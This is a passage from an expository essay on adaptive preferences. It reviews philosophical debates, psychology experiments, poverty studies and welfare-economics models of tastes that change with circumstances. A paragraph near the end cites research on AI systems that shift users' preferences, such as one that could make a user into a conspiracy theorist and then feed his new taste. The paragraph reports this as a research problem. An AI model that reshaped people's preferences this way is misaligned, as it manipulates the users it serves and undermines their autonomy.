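Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that these women's preferences were never deformed. She thinks Nussbaum confuses preferences with desires, meaning cravings that cause frustration when they go unmet. For Baber, to prefer one thing to another is to be disposed to choose it after due deliberation with all the relevant information. People can therefore prefer things they don't crave, and even things they have never heard of. For example, someone may prefer studying Sanskrit but choose Spanish only because nobody has told her about Sanskrit.

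On this view, Jayamma has the following ranking, from best to worst:

- a better job and no frustration;
- her present job and no frustration;
- her present job and constant frustration.

A woman who can't get a better job sensibly spares herself the frustration of hoping for one. Baber thinks she would readily take one if she were offered it. Her preference for a better job is unsatisfied, so the preference-satisfaction view can explain why she is badly off. The same reasoning applies to a woman who stays with a violent husband because she would otherwise be homeless. She is better off than she would be on the street, but would be much better off with a safe home of her own.

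Baber also explains why improving someone's life is better than teaching them to accept it. She has stopped craving bread and cheese to keep her weight down, but she would still eat them if they weren't fattening. Losing the craving spares her frustration without giving her what she prefers. A cheese that tasted as good without the calories would spare her the frustration and also give her what she prefers.

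If Baber is right, Sen's argument works against measures of happiness and felt desire but not against the preference-satisfaction view. But the practical difficulty remains, because surveys can't easily record what people would choose with better information and different options. A ministry that relied on Jayamma's report that she is content would still underestimate what she lacks.

Baber accuses Nussbaum of speculating about Jayamma's thoughts, but the claim that Jayamma would take a better job is also speculative, though very plausible. The case of Andhra Pradesh doesn't settle the dispute either. Baber says the programme told the women about options they already preferred, while Nussbaum says it challenged their entrenched preferences. Both accounts predict that the women would start demanding clean water.

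The two sides would disagree more clearly about a woman who knew she could have clean water, thought it over and turned it down. Baber accepts that genuine adaptive preferences exist, though she thinks they are rarer than many writers suggest. Her account seems to imply that this woman is better off without the water, whereas Nussbaum could say that she still lacks something important. Baber's explanation fits Jayamma's case better, because accepting a bad job does not show that a person has stopped preferring a good one. Vasanti's case is similar, since she thought the abuse was bad all along, and only her view of what she was entitled to changed.

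### When people choose the capabilities

Adaptation can also be a problem for the capability approach. Clark (2009) observes in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being* that writers often cite adaptation as a reason to prefer capabilities to utility, but seldom discuss what it implies for capabilities.

Robeyns identifies two places where the problem returns, one of which is the choice of capabilities to measure. If researchers ask a community to draw up the list, its members may leave out things they have learned not to hope for. People in a village where no girl has ever gone to school might list water, roads and a clinic, and the researchers would record no deprivation in education. Nussbaum avoids this by drawing up the list in advance, but she has to justify overriding what the villagers said. Sen hopes that political debate will lead people to question their priorities. That may well happen,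 but the people who have adapted most may be the least likely to speak up.

The problem also arises after people have gained a capability, when they decide whether to use it. The approach normally respects their decision, because it treats adults as capable of running their own lives. But someone may not realize that an opportunity is open to her, or may think that people like her should not take it. If the district opens an evening school and the goat-herding girl's mother doesn't enrol, an official may conclude that she prefers her evenings at home, when she may have assumed that the school was for men.

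## Do experiments show people devaluing what they cannot have?

People tend to think less of what they can't have, but the change is usually modest, and sometimes they want it more. Psychologists have tested this since the 1950s, mostly with small things such as posters, test scores and speed limits. They record how much people like something, put it out of reach and ask again, or they compare people who can have it with similar people who can't. There is no such earlier record for the widows of Singur. Nobody asked about their health while their husbands were alive, so we don't know whether they had lowered their expectations.

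### Rate, choose, rate again

The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice design in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this widening gap "spread", and for fifty years they explained it by cognitive dissonance. On this account, someone who has just turned down an attractive lamp feels better once she decides it wasn't so attractive. Elster compares dissonance to the fox's change of mind.

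Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that people can rate a chosen item higher and a rejected item lower after choosing, even if the choice didn't change how much they like either. Suppose 100 people each rate a mug and a lamp 5 out of 10, but because ratings are imprecise, each one is a point too high or too low. Half of these people really like the mug at 6 and the lamp at 4, and the other half the reverse. Everyone then takes the item they really like more. When they rate the items again, their errors are as likely to go up as down, so the chosen item averages 6 and the rejected item 4. An experimenter who sorts the ratings by choice will find a two-point gap, although nobody's liking has changed, because the choices show which of each person's first ratings was too low and which was too high. The mug's average across all 100 people is still 5.

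The same mistake can occur without any ratings. Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007) let four-year-olds choose between two of three stickers they seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker and the third. The children took the rejected sticker only 37 per cent of the time, and the experimenters concluded that rejecting it had made them like it less. But Chen and Risen point out that a child who picks sticker A over sticker B has probably ranked the three stickers ABC, ACB or CAB, and the third sticker, C, beats B in two of these orders. A child whose preferences never changed would therefore take B about a third of the time rather than half.

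Chen and Risen had 80 students rank fifteen art prints twice. Half of the students chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and the other half chose after it. A choice can't affect a ranking that came before it, yet the chosen print gained 1.75 places on the rejected one among the late choosers, against 2.20 among the early choosers, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The chosen print gained 1.94 places among the early choosers and 0.94 among the late choosers, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. On these figures, about half of what earlier researchers would have credited to dissonance was an artefact.

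Chen and Risen also offered a general proof that stable preferences produce spread whenever ratings are imperfect and both ratings and choices partly reflect what people like. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof is wrong as stated, although its conclusion holds in a particular case. But the mug and lamp example doesn't depend on the proof. Simulations in a methodological review, *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, also produced spread from random error alone.

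Researchers have since corrected the design. Chen and Risen added a group that chose last. Johansson (2013) instead misled participants about their choices, showing them pairs of faces and leading them to believe they had picked the face they had rejected. Participants later chose these faces more often and rated them as more attractive. The artefact can't explain this, because they had originally preferred the other faces.

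*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies with corrected designs and 2,191 participants. It estimated the effect at 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. It found no sign that journals had published only the successful studies. The effect is real, but it may not extend to every kind of choice. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large, preregistered online experiment on decisions under risk, with incentives for the participants, that found no support for the effect.

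Few researchers have followed participants for long. *When Flexibility Is Stable*, which reports a longer-term effect on people's liking for smells, describes two earlier experiments that tracked the change over time. In one, the gap between people's ratings of chosen and rejected books lasted the full thirty minutes of the experiment. In the other, people first grew to like the job they had rejected more, then came to favour the one they had chosen, and after ninety minutes had returned to their original preferences.

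These results are also hard to apply to the fox, who never had the grapes to turn down. Dissonance theorists have traditionally held that people change their attitudes to justify what they freely chose. *A multilab replication of the induced compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* (2024) tested this in another classic design with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Students who wrote an essay supporting higher tuition fees became more favourable to them than students who wrote a neutral essay. But according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, giving students a choice about writing the essay made no difference. Sleegers (2024), in *When replication fails*, warns that a failure in one design doesn't refute the theory. Still, anyone who explains sour grapes by dissonance needs evidence from people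 who had no choice.

### Failed tests and decisions made by others

The fox's situation is more like failing a test. In *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent (2020) ran six experiments with 1,304 people in Norway and the United States. In most, participants took a practice version of a cognitive test and received false feedback. According to the team's own account in Scientific American, *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, the feedback placed half of them in the bottom 20 per cent and half in the top 20 per cent. All then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how happy they would be with a score in the top 10 per cent on the real test.

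Those who had apparently failed expected a top score to bring them less happiness than the other group did. They also said the test had little to do with who they were or how they would do in life. When everyone then received a top score, the two groups were equally happy. The main exception was people with a strong drive to achieve, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them. The team replicated the main finding in two preregistered studies.

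The equal happiness suggests that the participants had misjudged what they wanted more than they had stopped wanting it, which is how Breakey reads many of Elster's cases. But those who first failed may have been happy because the top score surprised them, which could have hidden a real drop in how much they cared. People also differ in how strongly they protect themselves. In *The Ego's Bodyguard*, Heine, Schmukle and Dufner (2025) gave 1,744 people good or bad results on a bogus test and recorded how far they questioned its validity. People with high self-esteem or high narcissism reacted more self-protectively. If this also holds for auditions, a rejected violinist who is proud would be more likely than a modest one to decide that orchestras choose their players badly.

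Other people's decisions can also put an option out of reach, as in an election. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports a survey of 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. Each participant read one of five forecasts, supposedly by experts, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush, and then rated how desirable each presidency would be. Republicans rated a Bush presidency lower when the forecast made it seem less likely, and Democrats did the same with Gore. Both groups also showed a "sweet lemon" effect, in which people think better of an unwelcome outcome as it becomes more likely, though the effect was slight among Democrats. People who supported neither party showed no such trend, perhaps because they cared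 less who won.

A forecast also indicates how popular a candidate is, so some participants may have been following the crowd. Kay and colleagues therefore asked 203 Stanford students about a change in tuition fees that the university's trustees supposedly thought 20, 50 or 80 per cent likely. Students rated a very large change as more desirable the likelier it was, whether it was a cut or a rise. The likelihood of a very small change made no difference to their ratings. But students always rated cuts above rises, just as Republicans always preferred Bush. People moved their ratings towards what they expected without reversing their rankings, and Elster's condition on autonomous preferences rules out only reversals.

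In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin studied what happens when an expected change takes effect. She surveyed 29 San Franciscans shortly before the city banned sales of plastic water bottles and 50 in the week after, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. The later group viewed the ban more favorably, but this is weak evidence because the samples were small and made up of different people.

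Her second study compared 127 smokers in Ontario, surveyed two days before a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, with 121 surveyed two days after it. All of them had earlier estimated how much of their smoking they did in such places. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, the smokers surveyed after the ban lowered their estimates of their past smoking there, while the others did not change theirs. They seem to have played down how much the ban affected them. This resembles the fox's false belief about the grapes more than a new preference, since a smoker who misremembers where he used to smoke may like smoking there as much as ever.

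The third study, which Laurin preregistered, is the most convincing because it followed the same 621 Americans. They gave their opinions of Donald Trump in early December 2016, in mid-January and within three days of his inauguration. Pacific Standard reports that they were nearly twice as likely to become more positive after the inauguration as to become more negative. This was true even of people who disapproved of his performance at the inauguration and said they had learned nothing new about him.

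Three days is too short to tell whether the change lasted. *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown* followed New Zealanders for about five months after their government announced a lockdown in March 2020. Support for the governing party rose immediately among voters for the main opposition party, but returned to its earlier level after about 29 days. People may rally behind a government in an emergency for other reasons, so the study is only a reason for caution about early jumps. Other changes last longer. *Evaluating a tobacco-free university policy* reports that among staff who smoked at a Lebanese university, the share who wanted exceptions to a smoking ban fell from 79 to 59 per cent in a year. The two surveys did not track individuals, however, and some of the smokers who objected most may have left or given up smoking.

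People may also favour existing arrangements without having adapted to any recent change. Hamrak and Simonovits (2026), in *Status quo bias drives public support for drug policy in the USA*, asked 5,053 people about real drugs and hypothetical ones with the same properties. Support for keeping legal drugs legal was far higher than support for legalizing their hypothetical equivalents, while illegal drugs got less support than their own equivalents. This shows that the law affects how people judge otherwise similar substances, but not that anyone once wanted something different. Respondents may reasonably have feared the disruption that changing a law can cause.

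### When people want the lost option more

Psychologists have also observed a counterpart to Elster's counter-adaptive preferences, called reactance, in the laboratory. In a 1966 experiment by Brehm and colleagues, participants who learned they couldn't choose a particular record as a gift rated it as much more desirable. If losing an option can make people want it either more or less, adaptation is not automatic.

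Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) suspected in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* that people's response to a restriction depends on whether it is certain. They told 76 students that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. One group read nothing more, a second read that a law lowering the limits would definitely come into force, and a third read that the law would come into force if officials voted for it, which was likely. Students who were told the law was certain favoured lower limits more than those told of no law, and students who were told it was likely favoured them less. Both effects came from students who drove often.

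The students might have assumed that a law certain to pass must be a good one. Laurin and colleagues therefore asked 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving, and told half of them that the ban was in India. When the ban was certain, people who thought it would apply to them cared less about using a phone while driving than people who read about India did. They cared more than the India group if there was even a small chance that officials would reject the ban.

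These results don't fit easily with the tuition experiment, in which no outcome was certain and students still became more favourable as the odds rose from 20 to 80 per cent. The difference may be that a speed limit takes away something drivers are used to doing, while a tuition rise costs students money without forbidding anything, but neither experiment tested this. Laurin and colleagues also doubt that certainty is always enough, and give the example of a government suddenly announcing that it will arrange all marriages.

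Their account would still help explain why contentment can end so quickly. They suggest that citizens tolerate a regime that seems permanent and turn against it when they see similar regimes fall. Something similar may have happened to the women in Andhra Pradesh who began demanding clean water once a programme got them talking, although nobody measured how permanent they had thought their situation was.

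### Permanent and reversible colostomies

Speed limits and tuition fees are minor troubles, and experimenters can't ethically impose serious ones. Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues came close to such an experiment in *Happily Hopeless* (2009) by studying patients who had had bowel operations. After some of these operations, waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen and collects in a bag. Surgeons can later reverse the procedure for some patients but not for others, depending mostly on anatomy. Of the 71 patients, 41 had reversible openings and 30 had permanent ones.

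One week, one month and six months after leaving hospital, the patients rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7. They also placed themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst life possible for them, to 10, the best.

| Average score | One week | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Life satisfaction, reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Ladder, permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |
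| Ladder, reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |

The patients with no hope of reversal became happier, while those with better prospects did not. The two groups reported similar trouble with symptoms such as leaking bags, so living with the condition for six months can't explain the difference. Smith and colleagues suggest that people may put off the painful work of accepting a loss while they think they might escape it. While they hope, they may also keep thinking of a better life.

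The study has serious weaknesses. Only 33 patients gave scores at both the start and the end. Cancer was more common among patients whose procedure was permanent, and inflammatory bowel disease among those whose procedure was reversible, although Smith and colleagues adjusted for this. They also excluded patients' scores after surgeons reversed the procedure, and thirteen people had had a reversal by the six-month survey. The remaining patients in the reversible group were still waiting, and some may have been unhappy because they had expected to be rid of the bag by then.

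Patients in general may also overestimate how much they will adapt. *After Adversity Strikes* (Peeters, Smith and colleagues, 2012) reports two studies in which people with new disabilities expected their well-being to improve significantly but later reported little improvement.

Even if the colostomy result is sound, it measures patients' satisfaction, not their preferences. A man who has grown content with a permanent colostomy would very probably still accept an operation to reverse it. He has become happier without coming to prefer the bag. Baber draws the same distinction about Jayamma and her job at the brick kiln.

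He also remembers life before the operation, and the researchers could follow him from the week he left hospital. The girl in the village without a school has never had one, so no earlier rating of hers could show whether she once wanted it more. Experimenters could tell some girls in similar villages that a school was about to open and compare their answers with those of girls who had heard nothing. That would measure how the girls respond to new hope, but not how twelve years without a school had affected what they want.

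## Do people in poverty or under discrimination come to accept their lot?

On average, people who fall into poverty do not become satisfied with their lives again while they remain poor. There is better evidence that they come to think they need less. Acceptance of discrimination is harder to study, because many people have faced discrimination since childhood and some have good reason to hide what they think. Economists have therefore studied whether attitudes changed after events such as the arrival of television or of a woman leader.

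### Satisfaction during long spells of poverty

In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016) used a German survey in which the same people were interviewed year after year. Between 1985 and 2012, almost 54,000 people rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. They counted a person as poor if her household's income, adjusted for household size, was below 60 per cent of the national median. They compared each person's ratings with her own ratings before she became poor, so differences in temperament could not distort the result.

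If people adapted to poverty, the loss of satisfaction would shrink the longer they had been poor. Across 8,115 spells of poverty, it hardly did:

| Time in poverty | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | −0.23 | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| 1–2 years | −0.25 | −0.28 | −0.23 |
| 2–3 years | −0.22 | −0.17 | −0.25 |
| 3–4 years | −0.25 | −0.28 | −0.22 |
| 4–5 years | −0.27 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
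| Over 5 years | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.13 |

People in deeper poverty lost more than a quarter of a point. Those whose income was half the poverty line lost about 0.35 points, roughly as much as people lose when they separate from a spouse.

Only women who had been poor for more than five years showed a clear recovery. Clark and colleagues trace it to women who were at least sixty when they became poor, and suggest that widowhood may be involved. A widow may be recovering from her husband's death rather than getting used to poverty. The evidence for the recovery also comes from few cases, since fewer than 300 of the women's roughly 4,600 spells of poverty lasted more than five years.

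The pattern stayed the same after allowing for how far each household was below the poverty line, so deepening poverty doesn't seem to have masked any adaptation. Unemployment doesn't explain the pattern either. Earlier research had found that people don't get used to being unemployed, but fewer than a tenth of the spells of poverty began with a job loss, and the people in those spells recovered more than the others did. A harder problem is that the people who adapt best may also escape poverty soonest, which would leave the less resilient in the longer spells. Clark and colleagues repeated the analysis without the shorter spells and again found no adaptation, but nobody can know how those who escaped early would have felt had they stayed poor.

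*Poverty Profiles and Well-Being*, which uses German panel data from 1992 to 2012, also counts against adaptation. Among people who had been poor for the same number of years, those whose poor years were consecutive were less satisfied than those whose poor years were scattered. If people got used to poverty, one would expect the opposite.

The German results don't refute Sen. Clark and colleagues had to leave out people who were already poor when they joined the survey, because nobody knew how long they had been poor. Sen was writing about lifelong deprivation, and a German who becomes poor at forty remembers being better off. The results were similar regardless of how educated a person's father was, a rough guide to social background, but this is weaker evidence than a study that followed people who have been poor all their lives.

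### What poor households say they need

Being satisfied with life is also different from wanting less. Poverty researchers often show people a list of things, such as a car, a washing machine and a week's holiday, and ask why they don't have the missing ones. Many official statistics count a missing item as deprivation only if the person says she can't afford it. Someone who has stopped wanting a holiday because she could never pay for one will say she doesn't want it, and the statisticians will not count her lack of a holiday as deprivation.

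The sociologist Björn Halleröd tested for this in a 2006 article, also called *Sour Grapes*, using a 1998 Swedish survey of living conditions. He reasoned that adaptation takes time, so it should be most visible among older people and those who had been short of money for years. Kelly (2014), in *Subjective Well-being and the Measurement of Poverty*, reports that Halleröd found people with few resources were more likely to say they didn't want things, and older people with little money were more inclined to say this than to say they couldn't afford them. Long-term hardship also had an effect, but a weaker one than he had expected.

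Crettaz and Suter (2013), in *The Impact of Adaptive Preferences on Subjective Indicators*, used a Swiss panel to estimate the effect of each additional year in poverty. They took about 1,300 people, counted how many of the years from 2006 to 2010 each had spent in poverty, and examined their answers at the end. They allowed for differences in income in 2010, age, education, employment and household size. Each extra year in poverty had these effects:

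- it cut the odds that people blamed a lack of money for the things they didn't have by about 13 per cent;
- it lowered the income they said they needed to make ends meet by about 5 per cent;
- it raised their odds of being more satisfied with their household's income by about 9 per cent;
- it made no difference to their satisfaction with life as a whole.

After five years, the income people said they needed was 24 per cent lower. But only 1.8 per cent of the participants, roughly two dozen people, were poor throughout, so this figure depends heavily on what happened over shorter periods. Some of the satisfaction with income may also be relief. If two people earn the same in 2010 and one has just escaped three years of poverty, she has more reason to be pleased with her income, even if she never resigned herself to being poor.

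Together, the Swiss and German results suggest that poor people may come to think they can manage on less without being any happier. Kelly draws a different conclusion from interviews with 51 people in low-income families in Northern Ireland. They often compared themselves with people who were no better off, and lowered their expectations accordingly. Kelly considers life satisfaction especially vulnerable to adaptation, because people rate their lives by the quality of their relationships. But if a mother rates her life highly because she gets on well with her children, that doesn't mean she has got used to being poor.

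"I don't want it" can also express taste or pride. An eighty-year-old may have no use for a computer at any price, and a man who can't afford to invite friends to dinner may say out of pride that he doesn't care for company. Wealth also affects what people consider necessary. *Does widespread lack undermine the socially perceived necessities approach to defining poverty?* found a strong association in South Africa between owning things and judging them essential. Owning a fridge may persuade people that they need one, but people who think they need a fridge are also likely to buy one before other things.

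Many poor people readily say what they are missing. Kelly describes Rod Hick's (2013) analysis of British survey data, which compared people who found it hard to manage financially with those who did not. Those in difficulty had about 9 to 13 times the odds of lacking things for any reason, but 82 to 92 times the odds of saying they couldn't afford them. If most of them had persuaded themselves that they didn't want these things, the second figure would have been much lower.

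### Television, women leaders and lessons about equality

Even when people have always gone without something, researchers can observe what they say after their surroundings change. Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, followed people in rural India as cable television reached some villages and not others. Where it arrived, women reported more autonomy and less preference for sons, and considered wife-beating acceptable in fewer situations. More girls enrolled in school, and women had fewer children over the period, mainly because they waited longer between births. Some of the effects were as large as the difference associated with about five more years of education among women surveyed at the same time.

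Television gave these women no new jobs or legal rights, but it showed them women who lived differently. This may be enough to undo an adaptation, since people adapt to the options they believe they have. Viewers may instead have picked up useful facts, or learned which answers educated visitors like to hear. Schooling and births also changed, so viewers probably did not merely change their answers. Villages did not get cable at random, and those that got it might have been modernizing anyway, but Jensen and Oster argue that differences in earlier trends do not explain their results.

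A 1993 reform reserved the leadership of a third of India's village councils for women, and officials in West Bengal chose these councils at random. Beaman, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls*, surveyed adolescents and their parents in 495 villages there, asking, for example, how far the parents wanted each child to study and at what age they wanted the child to marry. Parents had lower ambitions for daughters than for sons, and girls had lower ambitions than boys. In villages that had reserved the post for two terms, the gap was 20 per cent smaller among parents and 32 per cent smaller among adolescents than in villages that had never reserved it. The gap in schooling between boys and girls also disappeared in these villages, and girls spent less time on chores.

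Young women's job prospects had not noticeably improved, so Beaman and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the leaders' example. This is some of the best evidence that low ambitions can depend on what seems possible. But it doesn't show that the girls had once wanted more and given up. Some may never have thought of a woman holding office until they saw one do it, and others may have always wanted to study but had parents who had only just agreed.

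Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran (2022), in *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes*, tested persuasion more directly. In randomly selected government schools in the Indian state of Haryana, pupils discussed gender equality in class for more than two years. Their attitudes became more favourable to equality by 0.18 standard deviations, equivalent to converting 16 per cent of the attitudes that opposed it. The effect persisted two years after the programme ended. It was no larger among pupils who were most inclined to give socially approved answers, which suggests that pupils were not just repeating what their teachers wanted to hear. Evidence from pupils' actions, such as signing a petition against dowry, was weaker.

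The programme did not noticeably raise girls' ambitions for themselves, which were already high. Many of these girls evidently wanted an education before anyone taught them about equality. Where attitudes did change, we cannot tell from the lessons whether the old or the new ones were more the pupils' own, because teachers had deliberately influenced the new ones.

### Private opinions and public behaviour

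People may also go along with a custom that they privately reject. In Saudi Arabia, husbands have traditionally had the final say on whether their wives work. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, questioned 500 young married men in Riyadh. In private, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in the room agreed. The economists paid for accurate guesses, so the men had a reason to guess honestly. A separate survey that concealed each man's own answer also found strong support for allowing women to work.

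The economists then told a random half of the men how many of the others agreed. Of the men who were told, 32 per cent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the wives of men who were told had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other wives. They were only slightly more likely to have found such a job, and that difference could have been due to chance.

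For some couples, the obstacle was that the husband underestimated his neighbours' support for women working outside the home, though an observer might have concluded that both spouses preferred the wife to stay at home. The economists questioned the husbands, so we don't know how many of the wives had wanted to work all along. The mistake isn't limited to Riyadh. In *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?*, Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 60 countries and found that people generally underestimated others' support for women's freedom to work outside the home.

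The political scientist James Scott argues that people under domination often know what they think but hide it. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he contrasts the "public transcript", which is what subordinates say and do in front of the powerful, with the "hidden transcript", which they share among themselves. He had lived in a Malaysian rice-growing village in the late 1970s, when combine harvesters were replacing the labour of the poor. Poor villagers were polite to the landowners in person but called them stingy in private, and some stole rice or worked slowly.

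Scott distinguishes two claims that writers make about people in poverty or under discrimination. The "thick" claim is that they believe their position is just, and the "thin" claim is that they believe only that it is inevitable. He rejects the thick claim almost entirely and finds the thin one more plausible, though he thinks writers exaggerate it too. Only the thin claim closely resembles adaptation, since it makes people's wants depend on what they think they can get. A labourer who resents his landlord, for example, may still never have considered owning land.

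Scott's argument is hard to test where researchers find no dissent, because he can reply that people are hiding it. It is strongest where a researcher has gained people's trust and heard them speak among themselves, as Scott did with villagers in Malaysia. It is also a reason to distrust short surveys of the powerless, especially when employers or husbands can find out what respondents said.

### Young people who turned down university

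Observers can also see adaptation where there may be none. In the early 2000s, the British government wanted half of all young people to enter higher education, and officials often blamed low aspirations when working-class teenagers did not apply. Michael Watts and David Bridges interviewed young people in the east of England who had rejected higher education. In *The Value of Non-participation in Higher Education* (2006), they argue that these young people's aspirations were different rather than low. Some valued work, family life or staying near home more than what a degree could offer.

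The interviews can't rule out adaptation. A teenager who has never met a graduate may say "it's not for me" because she assumes that no university would take her, and after enough years she may mean it. To find out, one would have to know what she would say if she were sure of a place and could afford it. But the same doubt applies to a barrister's son who never considers becoming a plumber. His upbringing also narrowed what he could imagine doing, yet government officials don't worry about his aspirations. The officials were treating what people chose as evidence of how they had come to choose it.

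### Telling adaptation from silence and ignorance

Suppose a garment factory opens near a village, and a woman there tells an interviewer that she doesn't want to work in it. She may have any of several reasons, and different things would change her answer:

| Why she says no | What would probably change her answer |
|---|---|
| She is afraid of what her husband would do | Asking her where nobody else can find out |
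| She thinks the neighbours would disapprove | Learning that most of them would not |
| She doesn't know that the factory hires women | Being told that it does |
| She stopped wanting paid work because she could never get it | A secure offer, perhaps after time to get used to the idea |
| She has tried factory work and dislikes it | Better work |

These reasons can overlap. A woman who believes for long enough that her neighbours disapprove may stop wanting the job, and then learning that they don't will no longer be enough for her to take it. It is therefore risky to infer adaptation from a single answer, or to rule it out because one remedy has failed.

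The Saudi experiment best isolates a single cause, because it changed only what the men believed about each other. The West Bengal study identifies the effect of women leaders but not why it occurred, since a woman in office may simultaneously change what girls know, what their parents approve of and what seems achievable. Cable television may also change all of these together. The Swedish and Swiss surveys show that people who have been poor for a long time tend to say they want or need less, but they can't distinguish people who have adapted from those who are too proud to complain. Sen's comparison of Kerala and Bihar has a similar weakness.

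In an experiment in India, Robert Jensen came closer to making the factory worker's offer. For *Do Labor Market Opportunities Affect Young Women's Work and Family Decisions?* (2012), he arranged for recruiters to visit randomly chosen villages for three years and help young women get jobs in call centres and similar businesses. Women there were about five to six percentage points less likely to marry or have a child during that time than women in other villages. They also said they wanted fewer children and hoped to work more steadily throughout their lives. Their wishes changed with their opportunities, as one would expect if the earlier wishes were adapted. But hardly anyone in these villages had heard of such jobs before, so ignorance could explain much of the result. To separate the two explanations, Jensen would have needed a third group of villages where people learned about the jobs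 but no recruiter came.

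## Can welfare be compared when preferences change with circumstances?

Economists can compare a person's welfare in two situations fairly easily if she would rank them the same way in either one. If her ranking depends on which situation she is in, they need a standard besides her preferences, and they disagree about what it should be. Jensen's recruiters in India, for instance, seem to have changed how many children young women wanted. Anyone who asks whether the recruiters made these women better off has to decide whether to judge by their earlier or later wishes.

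### Why economists take tastes as given

Most economic theory avoids the problem by treating tastes as fixed. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, quote Milton Friedman's defence of this as a division of labour in which psychologists explain where wants come from and economists work out what follows from them. This assumption is reasonable for predicting how much coffee people will buy next month, but it doesn't help economists judge a policy that changes what people want.

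Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, made the bolder proposal that tastes hardly change over time or differ between people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about. They thought that when behaviour changes, economists should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, including hidden prices such as the time and skill an activity takes.

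People who hear a lot of good music often come to want more of it. On Stigler and Becker's account, such a listener's taste for musical appreciation stays the same, but she gets better at producing it. Suppose an hour of listening gives a beginner two units of appreciation and an experienced listener four. Each unit now takes her fifteen minutes instead of thirty, so she consumes more, as she might buy more apples at half the price. Past heroin use, by contrast, makes euphoria harder to produce, so someone unwilling to give up much of it takes more heroin while getting less euphoria.

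If Stigler and Becker are right, the standard for comparing welfare stays the same when circumstances change. The goat-herding girl would have the same basic tastes as a girl in the city, and six years with the goats would only have made her better at enjoying them. But it is hard to tell a new skill from a new taste, because either could explain how she spends her days. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis has no direct proof and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. Even if it explained everything people buy, it would not show what makes their lives go well. Their thesis also implies that a heroin user who accurately foresees the harm is better off than if someone had stopped him, a conclusion many people will reject.

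The claim that people share the same tastes is doubtful too. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, a field experiment named after the earlier paper, Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014) found that people differed considerably on measures of risk-taking, competitiveness and confidence.

### Three comparisons

If tastes change with circumstances, economists face the problem of judging an economic system "with a measuring rod that itself changes with the system", as von Weizsäcker (2005) puts it in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*. How serious this problem is depends on how the rankings differ from one set of tastes to another.

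Suppose Pavel rates ways of living from 0 to 10. He first compares fetching water from a well (A) with having a tap in the kitchen (B).

| When Pavel gives the ratings | Well (A) | Tap (B) |
|---|---|---|
| After years with the well | 6 | 9 |
| After years with the tap | 2 | 5 |

The tap ranks higher in both rows, so anyone who holds the preference-satisfaction view can say that Pavel is better off with it. We don't need to decide which row is more truly his. Both rankings could still be wrong, for instance if he doesn't know that the tap water contains lead, but fixed preferences have the same problem.

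He then compares living on a farm (A) with living in a town (B).

| When Pavel gives the ratings | Farm (A) | Town (B) |
|---|---|---|
| After years on the farm | 7 | 5 |
| After years in the town | 4 | 6 |

As in Elster's example of town and country, each set of preferences favours the place where he formed it. Whether a government moves him or leaves him where he is, it can say that he prefers the result, and a critic can say that the decision goes against his other set of preferences.

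The same pattern arises when AI systems influence people. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Bob, who doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories, but would want it to if it had already made him a conspiracy theorist. They call a case normatively ambiguous when no single course of action is best by all the preferences the person could come to have. They also observe that telling a different story about the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. Pavel's ratings would likewise fit either a man who had learned what towns have to offer or one who had resigned himself to living there.

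Now add a city (C).

| When Pavel gives the ratings | Farm (A) | Town (B) | City (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After years on the farm | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| After years in the town | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| After years in the city | 6 | 4 | 5 |

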